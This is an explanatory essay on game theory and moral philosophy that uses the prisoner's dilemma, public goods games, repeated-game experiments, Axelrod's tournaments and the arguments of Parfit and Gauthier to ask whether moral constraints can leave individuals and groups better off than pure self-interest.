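# Why moral constraints can leave individuals and societies better off than pure self-interest

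## What the claim says, and how rational self-interest can leave everyone worse off

A moral constraint is a rule that an agent keeps even when breaking it would benefit the agent more in a particular case. Philosophers and economists have long argued that agents who accept such constraints can end up better off, in self-interested terms, than agents who each pursue only their own advantage, even though keeping a rule means giving up some gains, such as what an honest seller could have earned by lying. Biologists and designers of artificial agents have since taken up the same question. Most of the argument uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

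A game in this sense consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. A self-interested maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff to itself, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Such an agent need not be short-sighted or cold. Parents who love their children gain when the children do well, so a self-interested parent will take the children's welfare into account.

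Payoff here means what a player gets for itself, such as money, safety or years out of prison. Economists sometimes define "utility" so broadly that people maximise it whatever they choose, which means nobody can act against self-interest. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the most careful version of this section's argument, set that definition aside because a claim that is true by definition is not about anyone's actual long-term interests.

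### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the best-known game in game theory to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge.

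New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version with points, which is easier to reason about. Each player lays one of two cards face down in front of a banker, who turns both players' cards over and awards the points. One card means "cooperate" (staying silent, in the suspects' case) and the other means "defect" (confessing). The first number in each cell is the score of the player who chooses the row.

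| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. Both players face the same payoffs, so two self-interested maximisers both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

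In *The Samaritan's Curse*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2020) defines a Nash equilibrium as an outcome from which no individual can do better by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no such change is possible. Even the outcome in which one player cheats the other and takes 5 to the victim's 0 meets this weak standard, because any change that helped the victim would leave the cheat worse off.

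The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs, but their sizes matter too. A player gives up 2 points by cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 if the partner defects. The partner's cooperation adds 3 or 4 points to the player's score. Each player therefore gains more from the other's cooperation than they lose by their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this property led the philosopher David Gauthier to give the game a central place in his writing on morality. Steady cooperation also earns each player more than taking turns to defect, 3 points a round compared with an average of 2.5.

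### What counts as a moral constraint

Someone on an empty street at night finds a wallet with cash and the owner's address in it. People might return it for different reasons, only one of which is a moral constraint.

A prudent finder returns a lost wallet in the hope of a reward, or in case a neighbour is watching, but keeps the cash once sure there is neither. Enforced law works similarly on someone who fears prosecution, and it too fails when nobody could ever know. A finder with a social preference, a goal that gives weight to other agents' payoffs, to fairness or to how outcomes are shared, cares about the owner's loss and may return the wallet even when nobody is looking. But if the owner lives in a mansion and the finder is behind on the rent, the same preference may favour keeping the money or giving it to a shelter. A finder under a moral constraint returns the wallet even then,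 because it belongs to someone else.

*Moral norms and co-operation*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, makes much the same distinction between norms that limit what a self-interested person may choose and norms that change what the person wants. It describes internalised norms as rules that people follow even when nobody would detect a breach. It also cites the social theorist Jon Elster's caution that the sacrifice required to cooperate can become large enough to outweigh a sense of duty. A constraint in this sense is firm but need not be absolute. The wallet case separates constraints from social preferences more cleanly than real life, where the two are usually mixed.

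### The collective claim and the individual claim

The claim that moral constraints make people better off can mean two things. The collective claim is that everyone in a group is better off when all keep moral constraints than when none do. The individual claim is that a single agent is better off keeping those constraints than not keeping them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the collective claim is true, because if both players keep a rule against defecting, each gets 3 rather than the 1 they would get if both defected. But the individual claim is false, because a player who adopts the rule alone gets 0 rather than 1 against a defector, and 3 rather than 5 against a cooperator. Each player's constraint benefits the other player, and nothing in the rules of the game makes one player's constraint depend on the other's.

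The individual claim follows from the collective one only if my being constrained changes how others treat me or whom I get to deal with. Repeated dealings, a visible character, or a tendency of honest people to find one another might bring this about. An argument that relies on any of these has to show that it operates, and the one-shot game includes none of them.

In the collective claim, "everyone" means only the players. The two suspects in the original story are accused of robbing a bank, and the bank doesn't benefit from their silence. Cartels are a more common case. If all the firms in an industry show restraint and hold to a high price, they gain but their customers lose. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, explains that firms sometimes manage this because bargaining among producers costs little, while bargaining between producers and consumers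 is expensive.

### Parfit's argument

Parfit challenged the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. He asked whether such a theory could fail by its own standard. The argument that it can do so for a group has four premises.

1. The theory gives different people different aims. It tells me to make my life go well and you to make yours go well.
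2. How far each person achieves that aim depends partly on what other people do.
3. What each person does will not affect what the others do.
4. Each person can either take a smaller benefit or give a larger one to others, in such a way that if all give, each receives more than by taking.

By premises 3 and 4, each person does better by taking, whatever the others do, so everyone who successfully follows the theory takes. But by premises 2 and 4, if everyone takes, each person ends up with less than if nobody had. Parfit calls a theory with this result "directly collectively self-defeating". "Directly" means that the loss comes from people correctly doing what is best for themselves, not from anyone's mistake.

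Premise 3 is the most likely to fail. Parfit thought that true two-person dilemmas were rare outside prisons and game theory, because two people who deal with each other can usually respond to what the other does, and it is then no longer clear that defecting is the self-interested choice. In large groups, premise 3 tends to hold without any special arrangement, since one person's conduct will hardly affect what thousands of others do. Parfit's examples include commuters who each go faster by car, though all would go faster if everyone took the bus, and fishermen who each gain from a bigger catch while the stock declines.

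The argument supports a weaker conclusion than some moralists have wanted. Parfit rejected the claim that self-interest refutes itself and that moral people do better even on a selfish measure. When we all cooperate, each of us is better off than if none of us did, but each could have done better still by acting selfishly while the others cooperated. The Self-interest Theory is about what an individual has reason to do, and it succeeds on those terms. It would fail only as a collective code. Parfit observed that if self-interested people had to choose what rules to teach in schools, they would vote for some version of morality. But this shows only that they would do better collectively under such rules, and does not give an individual a reason to obey them after the vote.

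The trouble comes from people having different aims, so it can arise even when no one is selfish. Parfit imagines two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either save his or her own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater one. If both put their own child first, as ordinary morality seems to tell them to, both children suffer the greater harm. The same can happen to two lawyers who each give priority to their own client, and to governments that each put their own citizens first. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality needed revising to avoid defeating itself in this way. Mark Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, disputes the standard behind that conclusion, that no plausible moral theory can be directly collectively self-defeating.

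Parfit also argued that pure self-interest can be worse for a single individual. He imagined a driver whose car breaks down at midnight in the desert. The driver promises the only other motorist a large reward if she takes him home, payable on arrival. But he is never willing to do what he believes will be worse for him, and he cannot lie convincingly. He knows that paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he will not pay. The motorist can tell from his face that he is lying, so she drives off without him.

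The driver is worse off because of his disposition rather than any single act, since he never passed up a better option. Had he been someone who keeps promises even when doing so is against his interests, he would have got home and paid the reward. Parfit argued that the driver cannot simply decide on the spot to keep this one promise, because he knows he never acts against his interests, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. For such a person, the Self-interest Theory is *indirectly* self-defeating. It does not contradict itself, because it implies that he should become trustworthy if he can. But it also implies that paying the reward would be irrational, and it is odd for a theory of rationality to recommend becoming someone who would act irrationally.

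The desert case depends heavily on the driver's blush. If he could lie well he would get his lift and keep his money.

### The public goods game

The many-player version of the dilemma has a standard form, the public goods game. Four players get 20 tokens each. Every token that a player puts in a common pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, contributors or not, and every token kept is worth 1 to its owner. A player who contributes *g* tokens, when the group contributes *G* in total, ends up with

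20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The group receives 1.6 in total from that token. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

| Number who give all 20 | Each giver gets | Each non-giver gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

If all four players keep their tokens, each ends with 20, and if all give, each ends with 32. A lone free rider, someone who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing, gets 44 while the other three get 24. A player who stops giving gains 12 no matter how many others give, so in the Nash equilibrium nobody gives. With four players, the dilemma exists whenever each player's return per token contributed is between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25, giving shrinks the group's total, and above 1, even a self-interested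 player would contribute.

Three givers get 24 each, more than the 20 they would have had if nobody gave, while two givers get only 16 each. Parfit proposed that people ought to contribute if they believe that enough others will, and that a plausible threshold for "enough" is the smallest number of givers who each end up better off than if nobody gave. He noted that giving is still a sacrifice. With three givers, each could have had 36 by dropping out while the other two gave.

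The collective claim also depends on which rule people keep. In the token game, a rule of always giving everything produces 32 each if all four players keep it, but leaves a player who keeps it alone with 8. Matching the others is safer for the person who does it, but guarantees much less. FAO describes a 1984 model by the economist Robert Sugden in which everyone accepts that they must not free ride while others contribute, but need never give more than the others do. A range of contribution levels is stable in that model, from the purely self-interested level up to the best one. In the token game, four people who match each other at zero satisfy the principle as fully as four who match at 20, so a society of moral citizens can get stuck contributing far less than all of them would like.

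Concern for others can even backfire. In Basu's example, two rich players choose among three actions, and their choices also determine the income of a poor bystander. While the players are selfish, the game's only equilibrium gives them $104 each and the bystander $6. Then a visiting Samaritan teaches them to value the bystander's dollars as much as their own. Each player now has reason to give up $2 by switching to another action, which would raise the bystander's income to $10 if only one of them switched. When both switch, the bystander gets $4. Another pair of actions would have given the bystander $20 and each player only $2 less than in the original equilibrium, but that pair is not an equilibrium even with their new preferences. A shared rule requiring that pair would have helped the bystander, whereas the players' social preference, applied case by case, left the bystander worse off.

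### Markets and the state as alternatives

A reader of economics may object that selfish choices often work out well in markets. Arrow's paper sets out the theorem behind this objection. In a competitive equilibrium, households choose what they like best at given prices, firms maximise profit at the same prices, and everything offered is sold. If markets are universal, such an equilibrium is Pareto-efficient without anyone needing a moral constraint.

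The most important condition is that markets be universal. Everything that affects a person's welfare must be something that person buys at a price, and no firm's possibilities may depend on what other agents decide. The public goods game violates this condition because each token put in the pot gives 0.4 to each of the three other players, who pay nothing for it. If each of them paid the giver 0.3 per token, the giver would gain 0.3 overall and each payer would gain 0.1, so self-interested players would put all their tokens in the pot. But players receive their share of the pot whether or not they pay the giver, so they have no reason to pay.

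Even ordinary trade contains a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over a cap or keep it. Each is better off keeping the cap whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they swapped. If your own cap is worth 1 to you and the other's is worth 3, the payoffs are 4 for ending up with both caps, 3 for swapping, 1 for keeping only your own and 0 for ending up with neither, which is very close to the standard game. A market in caps works because something ensures that people hand over what they agreed to. A contract will do this if each side can tell whether the other has performed and somebody enforces the terms.

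In Arrow's account, such contracts cover too few transactions. Most transactions people might want to make about the future have no market today. A contract also cannot depend on an event if one of the parties will be unable to tell whether it has happened. His example is life insurance. If a company cannot tell customers with long life expectancies from those with short ones, it cannot offer each group the policy that would suit both the company and its customers. He thought this rules out far more mutually useful exchanges than one would first guess. Free bargaining can also fail. When a developer needs every parcel on a site, each owner can hold out for the whole gain, which may delay or prevent the deal.

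The other objection is that the state can remove the dilemma by fining every defector. In the two-player game, a fine of more than 2 points, if it is certain to be imposed, makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. In the public goods game, a fine of just over 12 for keeping one's tokens does the same. Parfit saw merit in this solution. He noted that situations are often easier to change than people, and that a penalty that works need never be imposed. If every deserter would be shot, for example, there may be no deserters. He thought inescapable taxation was the right answer for many public goods.

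Fines must be larger when detection is uncertain. If the authorities catch one defector in ten, the fine in the two-player game has to exceed 20 points to deter a self-interested maximiser. Detecting and judging defectors also takes resources. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 points a head more than mutual defection, so if enforcement uses up more than that, the players end up worse off than if they had both defected without it. FAO makes the same point about actual societies, where a central agency needs a great deal of information to avoid punishing the wrong people. Enforcement cannot reach some conduct at all. Parfit's example is helping strangers, since no police force can easily find the people who walked past without helping.

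Enforcement is also hard to start. A working system of law is a public good because it benefits people whether or not they helped set it up, so people can free ride on those who did. Parfit thought that political solutions often depend at first on some people who are willing to do their share without enforcement, though these solutions may sustain themselves once in place.

Arrow answered both objections by suggesting that generally accepted norms of behaviour compensate for the failures and limits of markets. In a passage that Quotewise's *Kenneth Arrow*, a page of quotations, attributes to him, he argues that without some trust in each other's word, people would have to arrange costly sanctions and guarantees, and would give up many chances to cooperate. This is a good argument for the collective claim, but Arrow also held that norms have transaction costs. Parents and teachers have to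 instil norms, and FAO compares norms to a stock of capital that wears away when people who keep the rules see many others cheating.

The case for moral constraints over fines and contracts depends partly on their relative costs, which vary from place to place. In a village, where people deal with each other daily and a bad reputation is damaging, neighbours can police one another without much help from conscience or the courts. In a large population of strangers, nobody gains privately by punishing a cheat, and according to FAO, rules that people enforce on themselves matter most there.

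## How far repeated dealings make cooperation pay without morality

A shopkeeper who short-changes a regular customer gains a little once and may lose the customer for good, so even a purely selfish shopkeeper has reason to be honest. More generally, if the same parties keep meeting, far-sighted self-interest may be enough to make them cooperate without moral constraints. The third premise of Parfit's argument then no longer holds, because what one person does today affects what the other does tomorrow.

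### How likely the next meeting has to be

Suppose two people play the standard prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after every round they have a fixed probability δ (delta) of playing another. Someone who gets *x* points in every round can expect *x*/(1 − δ) points in all. At δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can each expect 30 points.

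One player follows a rule that game theorists call grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. The other player can cooperate throughout and collect 3 a round, or defect now, take 5, and get 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, give the general version. The threshold is the gain from cheating a cooperator (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the cheat's payoff and the payoff from mutual defection (5 − 1).

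Tit for tat is a milder rule: cooperate in the first round, and afterwards copy the other player's last move. It punishes a cheat less, because one round of cooperation repairs relations. The most tempting plan against it is to alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next while the other player retaliates. This yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²) in total, so cooperation pays only if

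3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²),

or δ ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.6, a steady cooperator can expect 7.5 points against tit for tat, an alternator about 7.8 and a permanent defector 6.5.

Impatience lowers δ just as the risk that the game ends does. If there is an 80% chance of another round, and a player values next round's points at 80% of this round's, the effective δ is 0.64. That is high enough to sustain cooperation under grim trigger but not under tit for tat.

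These calculations assume that the threat to retaliate is believable. In grim trigger it is, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. In tit for tat, a player often does better by not retaliating. After a partner's single lapse, a player who retaliates receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, while one who lets the lapse pass goes back to 3 a round. By the same arithmetic as before, letting it pass is better whenever δ is above 2/3. A self-interested player would therefore often prefer not to carry out the threat, and one who cared about the partner's payoff would be even less willing to.

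### The folk theorem

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because many of them knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. If players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, an equilibrium can produce almost any average payoffs they could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves alone. In the standard game, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by always defecting.

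Steady cooperation, which gives each player 3 per round, meets this condition. So does an arrangement in which one player cooperates in every round and averages 1.5, while the other cooperates only in every second round and averages 4. The exploited player, if patient, will accept 1.5 when the alternative is permanent mutual defection, which gives only 1.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however likely another round is, because cooperating with someone who always defects only loses points. So the folk theorem shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, or that they will share the gains fairly.

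### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments around 1980 to find out which strategies do well in practice. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both. For the first, he invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first. For the second, Axelrod also invited readers of computer hobby magazines, and 63 programs competed. This time entrants did not know how long a match would last. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

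Axelrod attributed this success to five properties. Tit for tat is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, is not designed to outscore its opponent, and is simple. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* adds that opponents can easily recognise and predict it, and their best reply is then to cooperate.

Tit for tat cannot outscore an opponent in a match. As *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) points out, it either cooperates throughout or defects only after its opponent has. It wins tournaments by scoring fairly well against nearly everyone. When Knight and colleagues ran the surviving programs from the second tournament 25,000 times, tit for tat averaged 2.88 points a round, close to the 3 that unbroken cooperation would bring, and won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate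 program of the same kind, by Otto Borufsen, won 31%, so Axelrod's tournament might have had a different winner with different luck.

The mix of entries also helped tit for tat. Entrants to the second tournament knew the results of the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. The programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average. When Knight and colleagues added as many as four strategies from a modern library, tit for tat still won more often than any other original entry. But it did not make the top 16 among 272 strategies. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by machine learning rather than designing them by hand. These strategies cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker opponents.

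Axelrod also ran a simulation in which successful strategies spread. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation did well there because the restricted set of strategies had changed the game's equilibria, leaving none in which everyone simply defects. In his own simulations, which kept the equilibria of a game with a fixed end, defectors eventually exploited cooperators and drove them out, though partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

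### Mistakes, forgiveness and extortion

Tit for tat does poorly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate between scoring 5 and 0 until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Over a long enough match, the pair spend equal time in all four outcomes, however rare the mistakes are. They therefore average 2.25 points each, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin.

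Generous tit for tat avoids this by sometimes forgiving a defection. With the standard payoffs and a long future, a player can safely forgive one defection in three. Someone who defects once gains 2 points immediately. When they return to cooperating, they face retaliation two times in three and lose 3 points if it happens. The expected loss of 2 points cancels the gain, so any more forgiveness would leave the defector better off.

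Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be reversed. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and several programs from the middle of the rankings rose to the top. Borufsen's program, which can break out of alternating retaliation, finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues note that this comparison is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have made their programs more forgiving had they expected errors.

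William Press and Freeman Dyson described "zero-determinant" strategies, which let a player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate versions, the player's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the opponent's.

For the standard payoffs, one such extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating, and never after mutual defection. Someone who always cooperates with this player averages 1.91 points, while the extortioner averages 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains three times as much as the victim, but the victim cannot do better, because any other way of playing leaves both with the same or less. Self-interest on both sides therefore produces a good deal of cooperation, but on unfair terms.

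Extortion does less well among many players. When two of these extortioners meet, they end up defecting against each other permanently. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant and other strategies to Axelrod's tournament field, the zero-determinant strategies were scattered across the ranking. A generous zero-determinant strategy won, followed by Borufsen's program, generous tit for tat and plain tit for tat.

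### What people do when they may meet again

In laboratory experiments, a computer ends the game at random to reproduce the chance of another meeting. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University students each play between 23 and 77 repeated games, changing partners after each game. Students earned 50 points for cheating a cooperator, 25 when both defected and 12 when they were cheated. When both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48 points. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games, and the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

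| Reward for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ for equilibrium | Cooperated, δ = 1/2 | Cooperated, δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Students cooperated more when another round was more likely, at every level of reward. In the one case where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% in later ones. But cooperation could be rare even when it was an equilibrium. With a reward of 40 and a one-in-two chance of another round (δ = 1/2), fewer than one student in five cooperated.

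Part of the reason is that cooperating first is risky when you don't know what your partner will do. In the standard game, grim trigger is worth playing against a partner who is certain to use it too if δ is at least 0.5. If the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect, δ must be at least 0.6. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is worth playing even if only one partner in 17 reciprocates. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, which pools 2,415 people from 15 papers, supports this. By the seventh repeated game, 56% of people cooperated in the first round when grim trigger was worth playing at fifty-fifty odds, compared with 16% when it was not.

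People also had to learn how much the future mattered. For one fixed set of payoffs, the survey's statistical model predicts the following rates of cooperation in the first round of a game.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The evidence on motives favours the self-interested explanation. According to the survey, most players in one study by Anna Dreber and colleagues cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run. Generosity in the dictator game, where one person divides money with another who has no say, predicted cooperation only in repeated games where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In another experiment, Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players defected more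 in the last round, and few returned a partner's cooperation then.

### Reputation among strangers

People often cooperate with someone they will never meet again. Self-interest can still explain this through indirect reciprocity, in which people treat you according to how you have treated others. A trader who cheats a passing stranger may lose later customers who hear about it.

This requires information about past cheating to spread widely. Suppose that players change partners every round, and that each new partner knows with probability *q* whether a player has ever cheated. Partners who know defect against a cheat, and partners who don't know cooperate. A cheat then gets 1 from informed partners and 5 from uninformed ones, and honest play does at least as well as cheating only if δ × *q* is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, at least 56% of partners must know. If only half of them know, cheating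 does better for any δ below 1.

Knowing that someone defected may not be enough either, because a person who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat has also defected. If others hold that refusal against them, people have a reason not to punish cheats. To tell punishers from cheats, a newcomer needs to know what a partner's earlier partners had done, and perhaps what *their* partners had done before that. The people who supply this information must also be honest, which is itself a form of cooperation.

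In theory, even anonymous strangers with no records can sustain cooperation in a small enough group if each person defects after meeting any defector, because cheating then spreads back to whoever started it. John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested this in groups of 6 and 14, with δ = 0.9. According to the survey, cooperation rose slightly with experience when pairs stayed together and fell to about the level of a one-shot game when partners changed, whatever the group's size. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found stable cooperation in groups of four, but with payoffs that favour cooperation even in a single round.

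Records of partners' past behavior helped to some extent. Duffy and Ochs found more cooperation when players could see a partner's last action or the average payoff from the partner's previous match, but only the payoff information made a statistically significant difference. In an earlier experiment, Steven Schwartz and colleagues found significantly more cooperation when people learned how their partners had behaved before.

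### Hidden acts and large groups

Even a permanent relationship gives little protection against cheating that the victim is unlikely to discover. If the victim discovers an act of cheating only one time in ten, grim trigger deters it only if δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91, instead of the 0.5 needed when cheating is always discovered. If the victim can never discover it, the prospect of future dealings does not deter it at all.

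Many people still cooperate when information is noisy, provided it is fairly accurate. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama gave each player in a repeated game a private signal of the other's move. According to the survey, 78% cooperated in the first round when the signals were right nine times in ten, and 44% when they were right six times in ten. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43% would have cooperated under those payoffs without repetition, so repeating the game seems not to have raised first-round cooperation when the signals were poorer.

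In large groups, it is hard to punish only the free rider. In the four-player public goods game, a free rider gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round if the others stop giving in response, so the threshold is 1/2, as it was for two players. But withholding contributions hurts everyone, including the people who kept giving.

Mistakes make this worse. If each person accidentally fails to contribute 1% of the time, everyone in a group of four contributes in about 96% of rounds, but everyone in a group of a hundred does so in only about 37%. If any failure ended cooperation, the larger group would stop cooperating almost immediately. The group could agree to overlook a few failures, but that would give each member a reason to fail deliberately. Penalizing free riders individually can help, if somebody is willing to take on the burden of doing it.

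### When everyone knows the last round

Self-interested players who know which round is the last should never cooperate. In the last round they have no future dealings to protect, so they defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments with a known ending often cooperate for a while, and Dal Bó and Fréchette report that this cooperation reliably collapses near the end.

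Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how selfish players could rationally cooperate even when the game has a fixed number of rounds. In their main model, one player, Row, is almost certainly selfish, but her partner thinks there is a small chance, say 10%, that she can only play tit for tat. The partner could cooperate until Row first defects and then defect for ever. Compared with constant mutual defection, this strategy risks losing 1 point if Row is selfish and gains 2 points a round if she can only play tit for tat, so it is worth trying with as few as five rounds left.

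A selfish Row imitates tit for tat, so her partner learns nothing about her until late in the game. If she defected while her partner was still cooperating, she would reveal that she is selfish, and both would defect from then on. With many rounds left, one payoff of 5 would not make up for the lost cooperation.

Kreps and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and on the chance that Row is committed, but not on the length of the game. When the players are in an equilibrium that no other improves on for both of them, all defection comes near the end. With the standard payoffs, their formula confines it to the last 63 rounds if the chance is 10%, and to the last 603 if it is 1%. They call their bounds loose, so cooperation could last considerably longer. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory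 in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor of what people did.

The kind of doubt matters. If the partner suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, but everyone knows that the partner is selfish, both still defect throughout. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation until near the end is possible but not guaranteed. Uncertainty about when the game ends can also sustain cooperation, even without committed players. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough, but the same departure also permits nearly every other outcome that the folk theorem allows.

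In the tit-for-tat model, selfish players profit from the belief that someone might be committed to reciprocity. If it were common knowledge that nobody was, cooperation would unravel. But Row has no selfish reason in this model to become committed herself. A selfish Row can copy every move a committed Row would make, and she keeps the option of cheating near the end, so she does at least as well. This holds only if her partner cannot tell the two apart.

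## Why it can pay to be visibly unwilling to cheat

If people can tell before a deal whether a partner is committed to not cheating or is purely selfish, they can refuse to cooperate with selfish partners. A person might then gain from being unwilling to cheat, even in a single meeting with a stranger, when there are no future dealings to protect.

### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes raised the problem in *Leviathan* (1651) through a character he called the Foole, who claims that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them is called "injustice", but he asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would do him more good. His question is hardest to answer when the other party has already done their part, since he then has nothing left to gain from them.

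Part of Hobbes's reply was that people who depend on one another for protection will not knowingly take in someone who reasons like this, so the Foole can survive only if they misjudge him. But Hobbes did not expect this to keep most people honest. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Hobbes's answer as political, in that a powerful sovereign makes people keep their word. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people keep their word without a sovereign and benefit from being the kind of people who do.

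### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

The central distinction in *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) is between two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser is simply a self-interested maximiser. A constrained maximiser will pass up a gain to carry out a joint plan if the plan is close to both fair and Pareto-efficient, and if she expects to do better by following it than if nobody cooperated. If she thinks her partner is a straightforward maximiser, she defects too.

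The fairness condition protects the constrained maximiser. Esmaeili (2021) reports in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* that Gauthier includes it because someone known to accept any deal that beats no deal will receive offers barely better than none. She would turn down the unequal terms that the extortioner imposed in the repeated game.

The argument Gauthier first sets out for the Foole's side wrongly assumes that others cooperate with some fixed probability, whatever one's own disposition. On that assumption, straightforward maximisation wins, because with the standard payoffs a cheat gets 5 from a cooperator where an honest player gets 3, and does no worse against defectors. But constrained maximisers cooperate only with those they believe to be constrained. If everyone's disposition is plain to see, a straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everybody, while a constrained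 maximiser gets 3 from other constrained maximisers and 1 from the rest. In a population that is 40% constrained, she averages 1.8.

She does better even though she gives up 2 points each time she cooperates with someone who will cooperate anyway. So if people were transparent, moral constraints could leave individuals better off than pure self-interest in one-shot dealings.

### How well people have to read each other

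Gauthier called real people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but without certainty. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on three numbers: *r*, the share of constrained agents in the population; *p*, the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate; and *q*, the chance that a straightforward maximiser deceives a constrained agent he meets. The payoffs are T for cheating a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being cheated.

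Everyone starts from P. A constrained agent gains R − P when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and loses P − S when a straightforward maximiser takes her in. Her expected payoff is

P + *rp*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S).

A straightforward maximiser gains T − P whenever he takes in a constrained agent, so he expects

P + *rq*(T − P).

The first amount is larger if

*p*/*q* > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − *r*)(P − S)/(*r*(R − P)).

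The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating, and the second grows as constrained agents become rarer. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained agents (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

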